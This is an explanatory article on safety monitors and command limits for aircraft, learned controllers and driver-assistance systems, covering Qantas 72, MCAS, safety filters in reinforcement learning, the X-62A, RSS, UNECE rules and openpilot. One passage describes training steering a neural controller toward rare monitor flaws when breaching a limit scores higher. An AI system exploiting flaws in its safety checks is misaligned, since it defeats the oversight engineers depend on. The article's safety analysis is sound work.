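Each flight control computer on the A330 had a command channel and a monitoring channel, with separate processors, power supplies and memories. Both channels did the same calculations, and the computer stopped performing the affected task if their results differed by too much for too long. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a coding mistake in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

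Both teams worked from the same specification, however, and it required both channels to accept the second spike. Proving that each program matched its specification would not have helped. The channels did eventually disagree, but only because they sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. The first computer reported a fault about two seconds after the dive began. Control later passed to another computer, which used the same method and the same false data and commanded the second dive. Paired channels are good at catching a failed processor but much weaker against a false input or a mistake in the specification.

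Limiting the monitor's authority reduces the harm from any fault that the other defences miss. The limit has to cover the combined effect of everything the protection can do. On Qantas 72, two functions had separate limits of 4° and 6°, and a false angle triggered both together. MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 2.5° at a time, but two movements that the pilots did not reverse would add up to 5°. However, if the limit is tight enough to keep the monitor from injuring passengers, the monitor may also be unable to stop a real stall.

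### When to withdraw protection

A monitor can withdraw its protection when it no longer has trustworthy data. Airbus aircraft do this by changing from normal law, the set of control rules with full protection, to alternate law, which has less. During the second Qantas dive, this change removed the stall protection's 4° of elevator but left the other function's 6°, because that function also operated in alternate law. Withdrawal is effective only if it covers every function that uses the doubtful measurement.

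Withdrawing the protection when sensors disagree does not help if two sensors agree on the same false value, because nothing then appears to be wrong. When withdrawal does work, it removes the crew's protection while they are dealing with a failure. The crew of Air France 447 lost their stall protection this way before they stalled their A330 over the Atlantic in 2009.

Suppose the turboprop's sensors disagree on one flight in 100,000, and that when the monitor withdraws protection, one in 1,000 of those flights ends in a stall that the protection would have prevented. That is one accident per 100 million flights. Keeping the protection on would be safer only if false commands caused crashes on fewer than one in 1,000 of the flights with a disagreement.

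MCAS in its original form would have failed this test badly. The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on the flight before the accident, and that crew survived by switching off the electric trim. Two of the three flights on which MCAS is known to have acted repeatedly on a false reading ended in a crash. The A330's protection injured many people but released the controls within seconds. Three MCAS flights are far too few for a reliable rate, but the case for withdrawal is strong when a protection can keep pushing until it overpowers the crew, and weaker when its effect is brief and the pilots can easily overcome it.

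Another option is to replace the lost protection with a simpler one that uses different data. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a pitch limit that remains in place after an aircraft changes to alternate law. The limit is meant to delay a stall if a pilot holds the nose up for too long. Airbus had installed it on 20% of the A320 fleet and none of the A330s at the time of publication.

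A pitch limit cannot fully replace a limit on angle of attack. An aircraft with its nose 10° up, but descending along a path 20° below the horizon, has an angle of attack of about 30° and has probably stalled, although its pitch looks normal. The pitch limit still stops a pilot from pulling the nose too high, and it does not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

The crew need an alert when protection is withdrawn, because they may otherwise pull back hard and expect the aircraft to prevent a stall. The message should name the protection they have lost and any that remains. The monitor should not restore the lost protection just because the readings agree again, since the faulty sensor on Qantas 72 could look healthy between spikes.

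## Learned controllers inside an envelope

Whatever the primary controller, an envelope guarantees that a machine starting in its safe set stays within its written limits, even if the controller is a neural network that is still learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a valid filter, such a machine stays in the safe set throughout reinforcement learning, whichever algorithm adjusts the network.

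For the turboprop, climbing towards its 25,000-foot ceiling at 3,000 feet per minute, the guarantee holds under four conditions:

- The model is correct. If the monitor assumes that the aircraft can level off at 0.1 g but ice has reduced this to 0.08 g, the aircraft will pass the ceiling by about 100 feet.
- The measurements are true. If the altimeter reads 150 feet low, the aircraft will pass the ceiling by about 150 feet.
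- The list of limits is complete.
- The actuators have enough authority. If the elevator jams, the monitor may predict the overshoot correctly and still be unable to prevent it.

Every envelope depends on these conditions, but a learned controller can strain them more than a pilot or a conventional autopilot can. Suppose a flaw makes the monitor pass unsafe commands in one in a million of the conditions the aircraft meets. At ten checks a second, an ordinary controller would encounter the flaw about once every 28 hours. A training run of 100 million simulated steps would encounter it about 100 times. If exceeding the limit there earned a higher score, training would steer the network towards those conditions. Engineers who train a network with the monitor in the simulator should therefore investigate every breach, however rare.

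### Harm that the check permits

Rapid changes in torque, like alternating rudder inputs, can do damage even if the monitor would pass each command. If the turboprop's network moved torque back and forth between 60% and 95% as fast as its rate limit of 10 percentage points per second allows, it would complete a cycle every seven seconds, or more than 500 an hour, and the engine and gearbox would wear quickly. A monitor can catch this only if it keeps a running total, such as the number of large torque changes per hour, and has a limit for that total.

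The turboprop's limits on altitude, climb rate and torque do not cover thunderstorms, other aircraft or running out of fuel. Engineers who write an autopilot's rules know about these dangers even if the envelope leaves them out, but a network's behaviour depends on its training score. If the score rewards short flights and has no penalty for storms, the network may fly straight through one at 18,000 feet and 90% torque. The same team may well write both the limits and the score, so a danger they overlook will be missing from both.

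Training can also push a controller to the edge of its envelope and keep it there, because the fastest climb or the shortest path often lies along a limit. Any weakness in the monitor then matters more. If the aircraft exceeds a limit once per 1,000 hours at the boundary, a controller that spends 1% of its time there will cause a breach every 100,000 hours, compared with every 2,000 hours for one that spends half its time there.

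A controller can respect every limit and still fail at its task. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained networks to dock one simulated spacecraft with another. In one training arrangement, a safety filter overrode the networks at almost every step, and none of their test runs ended in a docking.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

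Engineers can train a network on its own and add the filter when the network enters service. This is simple, but the machine will then respond differently than it did in training, and the network may keep issuing the same unsafe command, which causes chatter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report tests on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. A network trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was active, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

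Keeping the filter on during training can also prevent violations, so engineers can train the network on a real machine. Training skips conditions that would lead to a crash, so it often takes fewer trials.

When a filter can change the network's commands, the training program has to record either the command the network requested or the one the machine carried out. For example, the turboprop's network might request a climb of 3,000 feet per minute and the filter might reduce it to 1,800. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the result to the 1,800, because the aircraft never climbed at 3,000. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make an exception for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the network's own current choices. These algorithms must record the 3,000 and treat the filter as part of the aircraft.

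The docking experiments support the exception. The networks that never docked were trained with an on-policy algorithm that recorded the filter's commands as if they were the network's own. Recording commands this way did no harm on a simple pendulum with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from commands the network did not choose. The off-policy algorithm rarely succeeded at docking under any arrangement, so the comparison is limited.

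Engineers can discourage a network from relying on corrections by subtracting a penalty from its score, $r$, whenever the filter changes a command:

$r' = r - \alpha\,\|u_{des} - u_{act}\|^2$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, which grows with the square of the excess. If the limit is 1,800 feet per minute, a request for 1,900 exceeds it by 100 and a request for 3,000 by 1,200, so the penalty for 3,000 is 144 times as large. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared penalty.

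#### Whether a filter costs performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit how good a network can become, although researchers have often assumed that it does because it blocks some of what the network might try. Their perfect filter changes a command only if the command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. It therefore leaves every command from a safe controller unchanged, so the best safe controller performs equally well behind it. Every controller behind the filter is also safe, so none can perform better than that.

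The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in the safe set, and that neither the machine nor the scoring changes over time. The training method must also converge, and the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. Practical filters often use a safe set smaller than the largest possible one. If the best route passes through safe conditions that the filter refuses, the network cannot learn it.

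Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in a walled square, with two tasks and five training runs for each method. One filter simulated a backup manoeuvre until the car reached a safe stop, and it allowed no violations. Another used a neural network's estimate of which conditions were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two training methods that had no filter. Networks with either filter scored at least as well as those without one. The results support the theory for a machine that can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

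*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same method to robots in a competitive game. Each network trains with the filter it will have in service and learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. The filter relies on learned estimates of safety, so its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports tests on three simulated systems with both the filter and the penalty removed. In one, a network balancing a pole on a cart had to update its command about every 0.17 seconds instead of every 0.31. The tests do not show how much of the change came from removing the filter and how much from removing the penalty.

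### Whether networks come to depend on the filter

A network depends on its filter if it performs much worse when engineers switch the filter off. Hamilton and colleagues tested for this dependence in 880 networks, using a pendulum and two docking tasks, four types of filter and two training algorithms. They trained ten networks in each arrangement, starting from different random numbers, then ran each network 100 times with the filter on and off.

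*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison, testing each method in 1,000 random layouts where a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives these results alongside those for Hamilton and colleagues' on-policy networks. The docking filters found unsafe commands either by simulating a backup manoeuvre or by using a precomputed safe set.

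| Task | Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simulated backup | Filter only | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D, simulated backup | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D, simulated backup | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D, simulated backup | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D, simulated backup | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
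| Docking in 2D, precomputed set | Filter only | 85% | 83% |
| Docking in 2D, precomputed set | Filter and penalty | 88% | 89% |
| Robot among obstacles | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot among obstacles | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Even within one arrangement, whether a network did so depended on the random numbers at the start of training. Penalties usually reduced the dependence but did not always remove it. In Yang and colleagues' test, a network trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4% of layouts. The network trained with only a filter did worse than that when the filter was removed. The filter had always prevented collisions, so the network had little reason to learn to avoid them.

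Success rates can hide a network's dependence on its safety filter. The docking networks trained with the precomputed safe set and no penalty succeeded almost as often without the filter as with it. But in an average unfiltered run they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps, compared with about one step in 700 for networks trained with the penalty. When the filter was on, it intervened in about 70% of the unpenalised networks' steps, so they were operating at the boundary for most of each run.

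Yang and colleagues want networks that no longer need a filter, partly because a walking robot's position estimates may be too noisy for one. They trained a network with both a filter and a penalty, then ran it on a humanoid robot without the filter. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. Removing the filter makes less sense for an aircraft that can carry one, because a network alone cannot guarantee safety. In the obstacle simulation, removing the filter increased the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

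A network's dependence on its safety filter matters even when the filter is always fitted, because a monitor may disable the filter if sensors disagree. A flight controller as dependent as Yang and colleagues' filter-only network would then fail about six times in ten, while the crew were dealing with another fault. Engineers should therefore test a network with the filter off, even if they intend to keep it on in service.

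The choice of training method depends on whether performance with or without the filter matters more. Hamilton and colleagues judged networks mainly by their performance without a filter, and their top-ranked method was training with a penalty for violations but no filter. In 2D docking with the precomputed set, however, networks trained that way succeeded in 67% of runs with the filter on, compared with 88% for networks trained with both a filter and a penalty.

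### AI dogfights on the X-62A

Learned controllers have also flown a full-size fighter, the X-62A, which later carried Guardrails while a human flew it. The learned-controller flights were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) had flown different AI algorithms on the aircraft with a safety pilot on board.

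According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots monitored its systems and switched between AI agents but never had to take over. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart, too little time for a safety pilot to notice, understand and correct a sudden error.

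The Air Current reports that the aircraft also had automatic "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits. They date from the late 1990s and remained unchanged when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022, according to the same report. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains how the trips work. The aircraft confines experiments to a small envelope inside the F-16's full one. If an experiment crosses a boundary, a trip switches off the experimental controller and restores normal F-16 handling, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. The trips therefore disconnect a learned controller, whereas Guardrails corrects commands.

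According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had historically been off limits because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The trips provided control independent of the AI. They probably also made it easier to change the AI quickly. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights without redesigning the protection each time.

The flights are good evidence that engineers can test learned controllers on a fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence of how often such a controller fails. The software kept changing, and even 21 flights with identical software and no takeovers would be compatible with a takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight. The record of takeovers also excludes automatic disconnections, because the automatic trips are separate from the pilots' switch. Breaking Defense (2024) relays a DARPA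 video's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, but this is the programme's own assessment. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the X-62A work will inform the development of Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of these uncrewed aircraft within a decade. They will have no safety pilot, the last layer of protection on the X-62A, so their designers will have to provide a replacement.

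### The hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

A missing limit is easier to add before an aircraft flies. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore analysed a hypothetical test called "Have Leash" before anyone built the system. A neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter based on control barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the wingman within a geofence. Safety trips would form a second layer, and a safety pilot would be the last layer.

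The method starts from losses, such as deaths or a destroyed aircraft, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. From each hazard, the analysts derive a high-level safety constraint. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the ground station, the lead pilot and the components inside the wingman. For every control action in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, work out how each could happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

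The filter's own actions need this analysis too. The table applies the four categories to the example of a filter turning the wingman away from a geofence.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | The turn takes the wingman into the lead aircraft's path |
| Not given when needed | The filter has an old geofence position and lets the wingman cross the new one |
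| Given at the wrong time | The turn starts too late to keep the wingman inside |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The filter ends the turn while the wingman is still heading for the boundary |

In the first three examples, the neural network could be working perfectly, so the method can find hazards that come from how components interact, even if none of them has failed. People still have to think of each hazard, and a completed analysis is not evidence that the aircraft would fly safely.

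The plan would also let engineers test the wingman in stages. The lead aircraft could be a computer simulation, a person in a ground simulator or a real aircraft. The first two would send the wingman artificial position signals, so a collision would harm nobody. An earlier test called Have Raider, which used a conventional controller, took a similar precaution. Its automatic collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Engineers can use such recordings to count nuisance activations before they let a monitor move the controls.

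### Taxiing by camera

A neural network can also supply the measurements. A taxiing aircraft might use a camera and a network to estimate its distance from the runway centreline, then steer with a simple written rule. If the network is wrong, a monitor that uses the same estimate will be wrong too. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) points out that most safety filters assume perfect measurements, and presents a filter designed for images that an attacker may have altered slightly to mislead the network.

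The filter repeats these steps ten times a second:

1. It takes the image from the camera and considers every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount in each pixel. The true image must be among them if the attack stays within that amount.
2. A verification tool calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on what the network could output for any of these images.
3. The filter widens the bounds by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure after training. The result is a range, $X$, that contains the aircraft's true position and heading.
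4. It checks the steering command against every condition in $X$ and every disturbance in an assumed range, $D$. The command passes if the worst result is still in the safe set:

$\min\limits_{s \in X,\; d \in D} h\big(x_{next}(s,u,d)\big) \ge 0$

Here $x_{next}$ is the aircraft's condition one step after starting from $s$ with command $u$ and disturbance $d$. If the check fails, the filter sends the command with the best worst-case result.

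Suppose the altered image could place the aircraft anywhere from 5 to 9.5 metres left of the centreline, and the network's ordinary error is at most 0.3 metres. The filter then treats any position from 4.7 to 9.8 metres as possible. If the runway edge is at 10 metres, the filter refuses commands to steer further left, even if the network's best estimate is 6 metres.

#### Results and assumptions

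Rober and colleagues tested the GUARDIAN filter in a flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway 20 metres wide. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.021 on the network's input scale. It steered the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but with GUARDIAN the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the altered images, and none left the runway. Each check took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds available.

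At one point, the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway edge. No command could make every position in that range safe, so the check failed. The filter ordered a maximum right turn, which moved the aircraft in the safe direction wherever it was. The proof requires that, near the boundary, the same steering direction be safe for every position in the range. If an image could mean that the aircraft was at either the left or the right edge, a right turn could steer it off the runway.

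Engineers can check part of this assumption in advance, but the filter has to check during operation that the range is small enough. The proof also requires the aircraft to start in the safe set. It covers only machines with one control input, or with several inputs that engineers can treat separately. The safe set comes from a grid calculation, which suits the three variables in the taxiing example but not models with many variables.

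In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Under attack, an ordinary filter let the vehicle leave the permitted area, while GUARDIAN kept it inside in all the sample runs. GUARDIAN was more cautious where the arrangement of landmarks made the estimate easier to corrupt. This is an advantage over a fixed safety margin, which must be large enough for the worst location and is therefore larger than needed everywhere else.

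All these results come from simulation, and the guarantee covers only changes within the chosen bound. Glare, or snow over the centreline, could change many pixels by far more than 0.021. A designer could raise the bound to include such images, but the range of possible positions would grow, and the filter would intervene more often or lose its guarantee.

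## Limits on automated driving commands in road vehicles

Unlike the turboprop, a car can usually brake to a stop and stay there as a backup. From 90 km/h on a dry road, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²) takes about 39 metres. On an empty road, a monitor would need to predict only a few seconds ahead.

Most of the danger on roads comes from other road users, so a car's safety envelope has to include assumptions about what they will do. A car driving at a legal speed on the wrong side of the road exceeds none of its mechanical limits. Stopping is not always safe either, since a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway depends on every driver behind it to stop too. A turboprop's ceiling of 25,000 feet stays the same whatever other aircraft do, but the safe speed behind a lorry changes as soon as the lorry brakes.

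### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another, RSS considers a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes more gently than the front car. The minimum distance is the gap at which they still do not collide:

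$d_{min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \dfrac{a\rho^2}{2} + \dfrac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \dfrac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds.
- $b_f$ is the hardest the front car might brake.

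Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with $\rho$ at 0.5 seconds, $a$ at 2 m/s², $b_r$ at 5 m/s² and $b_f$ at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds and another 96.1 while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 55 metres, or 1.8 seconds of travel. If the gap shrank to 40 metres, an RSS monitor would refuse a learned driving system's command to hold speed and brake instead. The full model has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

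The distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², the distance rises to 79 metres. If the designer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it falls to 21 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast argued in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that allowing for the worst tyres, slopes and road surfaces could make a car far more restricted. Supporters of RSS fairly reply that every driver relies on such assumptions and that the formula at least lets a regulator inspect them, but someone still has to choose the values.

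RSS also relies on the measured distances and speeds being correct. If the sensors miss a stationary lorry, RSS does not calculate a safe distance from it. Mobileye addresses this by building two separate pictures of the road, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This helps only if the same conditions do not cause errors in both.

Critics also object that RSS is meant only to stop a car from causing a crash, not to keep it out of one. For example, another driver could pull into the 55-metre gap and brake immediately. Supporters reply that no controller can prevent every mistake by others, and that a car should be held responsible only for its own. But drivers in other lanes tend to move into large gaps, and each time the rear car has to drop back again. Only driving data, not the mathematical proof, can show how this trade-off affects crash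 rates.

### Legal limits on steering and lane changes

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for many countries. Its *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) covers steering equipment. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises and remains responsible. Some of these systems go beyond what Regulation 79 permits. The table gives the main numerical limits in the original text of Regulation 171, which UNECE has since begun to amend.

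| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration when keeping a lane, cars and vans | 3 m/s², with exceptions |
| Sideways acceleration when keeping a lane, buses and lorries | 2.5 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration when changing lane | 1.5 m/s² on top of the curve's own, and 3.5 in total |
| Sideways jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second |
| Braking that a lane change may force on an approaching car | 3 m/s² |
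| Steering force a driver needs to override the system | 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg |

The jerk limit gives the driver time to notice a wrong steering movement, because the system takes about 0.6 seconds to go from zero to 3 m/s². The regulation sets no general numerical limit for ordinary braking and acceleration, but requires them to remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic unless harder braking is needed for safety.

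The lane-change rule resembles RSS in that it limits what the car may demand of somebody else. If the car travels at $v$ and a faster car approaches in the next lane at $w$, the gap $d$ must be large enough for the faster car to wait $A$ seconds, slow to $v$ at 3 m/s², and still be one second's travel behind:

$d \ge (w - v)A + \dfrac{(w - v)^2}{2 \times 3} + v \times 1$

$A$ is 0.4 seconds if the system has had the approaching car in full view for at least a second during its own sideways movement, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. At 90 km/h, with another car approaching at 130 km/h, the gap must be at least 50 metres in the first case and 61 in the second.

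If the sensors detect nothing behind the car, the system must assume that another car is just beyond their range and travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car whose rear sensors reach only 40 metres could not start this lane change, even if the road were empty.

### When a cap prevents an emergency manoeuvre

Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h when it detects a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. Its controller may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², the limit in the Toyota code for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car would need 89 metres to stop, so it would hit the vehicle at about 52 km/h. Braking at 5.2 m/s² would stop it just in time.

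The cap still has a purpose, because a controller that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind the vehicle. UNECE handles the conflict by requiring a separate automatic emergency braking system, which the assistance system may not switch off or suppress while it is braking. Regulation 171 defines an imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid, and the example meets that definition. A low cap on the assistance system is therefore acceptable only if the emergency system works at the speed in the example and recognises that kind of obstacle.

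Steering caps can do similar harm. At 90 km/h, a car limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration cannot follow a curve with a radius smaller than 208 metres. If the curve tightens to 180 metres, the car needs 3.5 m/s². With its steering held at the cap, it would drift 0.85 metres outwards in about two seconds, enough to move it from the middle of a typical lane to the edge.

In 2020 the United Kingdom proposed letting lane-keeping systems exceed the cap in Regulation 79 in this situation, according to *UN R79* (2020), a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A later draft replaced the proposal. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the Netherlands opposed another proposal on the same cap in 2021. There is a reasonable case on each side. One argument for the cap is that a driver can more easily predict a system that never steers harder than a fixed amount.

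Regulation 171 lets cars and vans exceed 3 m/s² if the system shows the driver the situation that calls for it, stays predictable and controllable, keeps to the speed limit, and is not warning the driver about inattention at the time. The last condition removes the extra steering when the driver is least able to help, so the system must slow down before the curve, which the regulation requires it to be able to do. When the system reaches the limits of its abilities, it must also keep giving what steering support it can, because a sudden loss of steering in a curve would be worse than a weak correction.

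### Driver warnings and takeover requests

Regulation 171 relies on an attentive driver, so it also limits how long the system may tolerate inattention. For a driver who looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the latest times for each response are:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
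| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop |

A car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres before the first request and 650 metres before it must begin to stop. The sequence works well when a driver falls ill on a clear road, but poorly when there is an obstacle 100 metres ahead. When drivers let go of the wheel, the system must also ask them within five seconds to put their hands back on it, or within ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. It can track hands and eyes, but UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is concentrating on driving.

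UNECE's working party endorsed looser rules for assisted driving in January 2026. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that they would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on elsewhere. ETSC calls the technology risky. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that assistance might become too similar to full automation. The concern is plausible, because a driver who rarely needs to act may watch less carefully while remaining legally responsible.

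UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that drive a vehicle within its lane on motorway-type roads at speeds up to 130 km/h. The system must handle failures and emergencies itself, although the driver can override it at any time. When the driver must take over again, for example because lane markings have disappeared, the system issues a transition demand and stops showing films or other entertainment on the vehicle's own screens. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can include stopping.

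#### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

In June 2026 the same UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A parallel text covers countries with other approval systems, including the United States. Each of these countries is then expected to start its own process for bringing the text into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

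The new rules rely less on fixed caps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a machine-learned driving system, whose most dangerous mistakes may be ordinary commands at the wrong moment. However, outsiders will find an approval harder to check than compliance with a fixed limit such as 3 m/s².

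*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of system under the rules. One kind needs a person ready to take over and must bring the car to a safe, controlled state if that person fails to respond, while the other needs no such person. The handover provisions are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC that would bring the car to its safe state whenever too little time remains for a proper handover.

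### How openpilot checks a command

The company comma.ai develops openpilot, which owners can install in many existing cars. A neural network generates a path from camera images, and conventional software turns the path into steering and speed commands. A separate device called the panda, with its own processor and firmware, sits between that software and the car's internal network.

comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The check on a steering command works as follows:

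1. When the panda starts with its safety firmware, it sends nothing. opendbc, the project that contains the firmware, explains that the software must first select a safety mode, and that release versions disable some of the less restrictive modes.
2. The driver turns on cruise control, and the firmware sets a variable called "controls_allowed". *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on comma.ai's blog, explains that this variable determines whether control messages may reach the car.
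3. The network proposes a path, and the software requests a steering torque to follow it.
4. The firmware compares the torque with a fixed range, with the previous torque, and with what the steering motor is actually producing.
5. If the request fails a check, or the driver has taken over, the firmware blocks the message.

An early version of the firmware for Toyota cars limited torque commands to between −1,500 and 1,500 in the car's own units. Commanded torque had to take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to the maximum, so at 100 messages a second, each message could add at most 10 units. Commanded torque also could not exceed the motor's actual torque by more than 350. Suppose the last command was 600, the motor is producing 500, and a software fault requests 900. The request is within the fixed range, but the firmware blocks it because it exceeds both the rate limit of 610 and the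 motor-based limit of 850.

openpilot's main software applies the same limits before it sends a message. A request just outside the range is therefore normally clamped there, and the firmware has to block a message only if the software has made a mistake. The Toyota steering unit ignores torque commands outside the fixed range as well, which gives the car a third layer that comma.ai did not write.

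According to *Safety*, openpilot's steering limits allow a car to move one metre sideways after 0.9 seconds of maximum steering, which corresponds to a steady acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². At that rate, a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, would cross the marking in just over 0.8 seconds. An alert driver with hands near the wheel might catch such an error, but a distracted one almost certainly would not. Like other command limits, those in the firmware also cannot distinguish a gentle turn around a parked lorry from a gentle turn into it.

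Anyone can inspect the code, which is an advantage over a closed system. However, comma.ai's only support for saying that it follows industry safety standards and tests every release is its own word, and it provides openpilot without a warranty. Neither these claims nor the code shows how often cars using openpilot crash. An owner can also compile different firmware. comma.ai bars modified versions from using its trademark if they change the safety code, requires them to pass the full set of safety tests, and threatens to ban offenders from its servers. These measures may discourage unsafe changes, but they cannot stop an owner from driving with the checks removed.

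### Conventional systems beside a learned driver

openpilot's firmware checks commands without looking at the road. A more ambitious design runs a second, conventional driving system beside an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a path. The conventional system identifies lanes, vehicles and pedestrians separately, then uses written rules to judge the network's path or produce its own.

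In January 2026, Nvidia described the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to Nvidia, a neural network does most of the driving while a conventional system runs in parallel, and an evaluator switches to the conventional system when confidence in the network is low. This is close to the Simplex architecture, but harder to achieve because the backup must also interpret traffic.

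The two systems can disagree even when neither has failed. If a van blocks the lane, the network may plan to cross the centre line and pass it, while the conventional system treats the line as a limit and stops. Stopping is safe but leaves the car stuck. The network may also slow for an overturned trailer that the conventional system does not recognise, in which case switching to the conventional system would be less safe.

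For braking, the evaluator can choose whichever system brakes harder, though this causes more false stops. Steering has no rule this simple. If one system plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average of the two paths leads into the obstacle, so the evaluator has to select one complete path and keep to it.

Nvidia's account is evidence of how the company intends the system to work, but not of how well the evaluator chooses between the two systems. The CLA's five-star rating in 2025 from Euro NCAP, an independent crash-testing programme, does not measure this either, because it covers crash protection and set accident-avoidance tests. An independent assessment would need records of every disagreement, including those in which the evaluator kept the network in control, and would have to compare each choice with what the other system would have done. It would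 also need the distance driven and the number of dangerous situations both systems missed.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA is similarly cautious, calling the new UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

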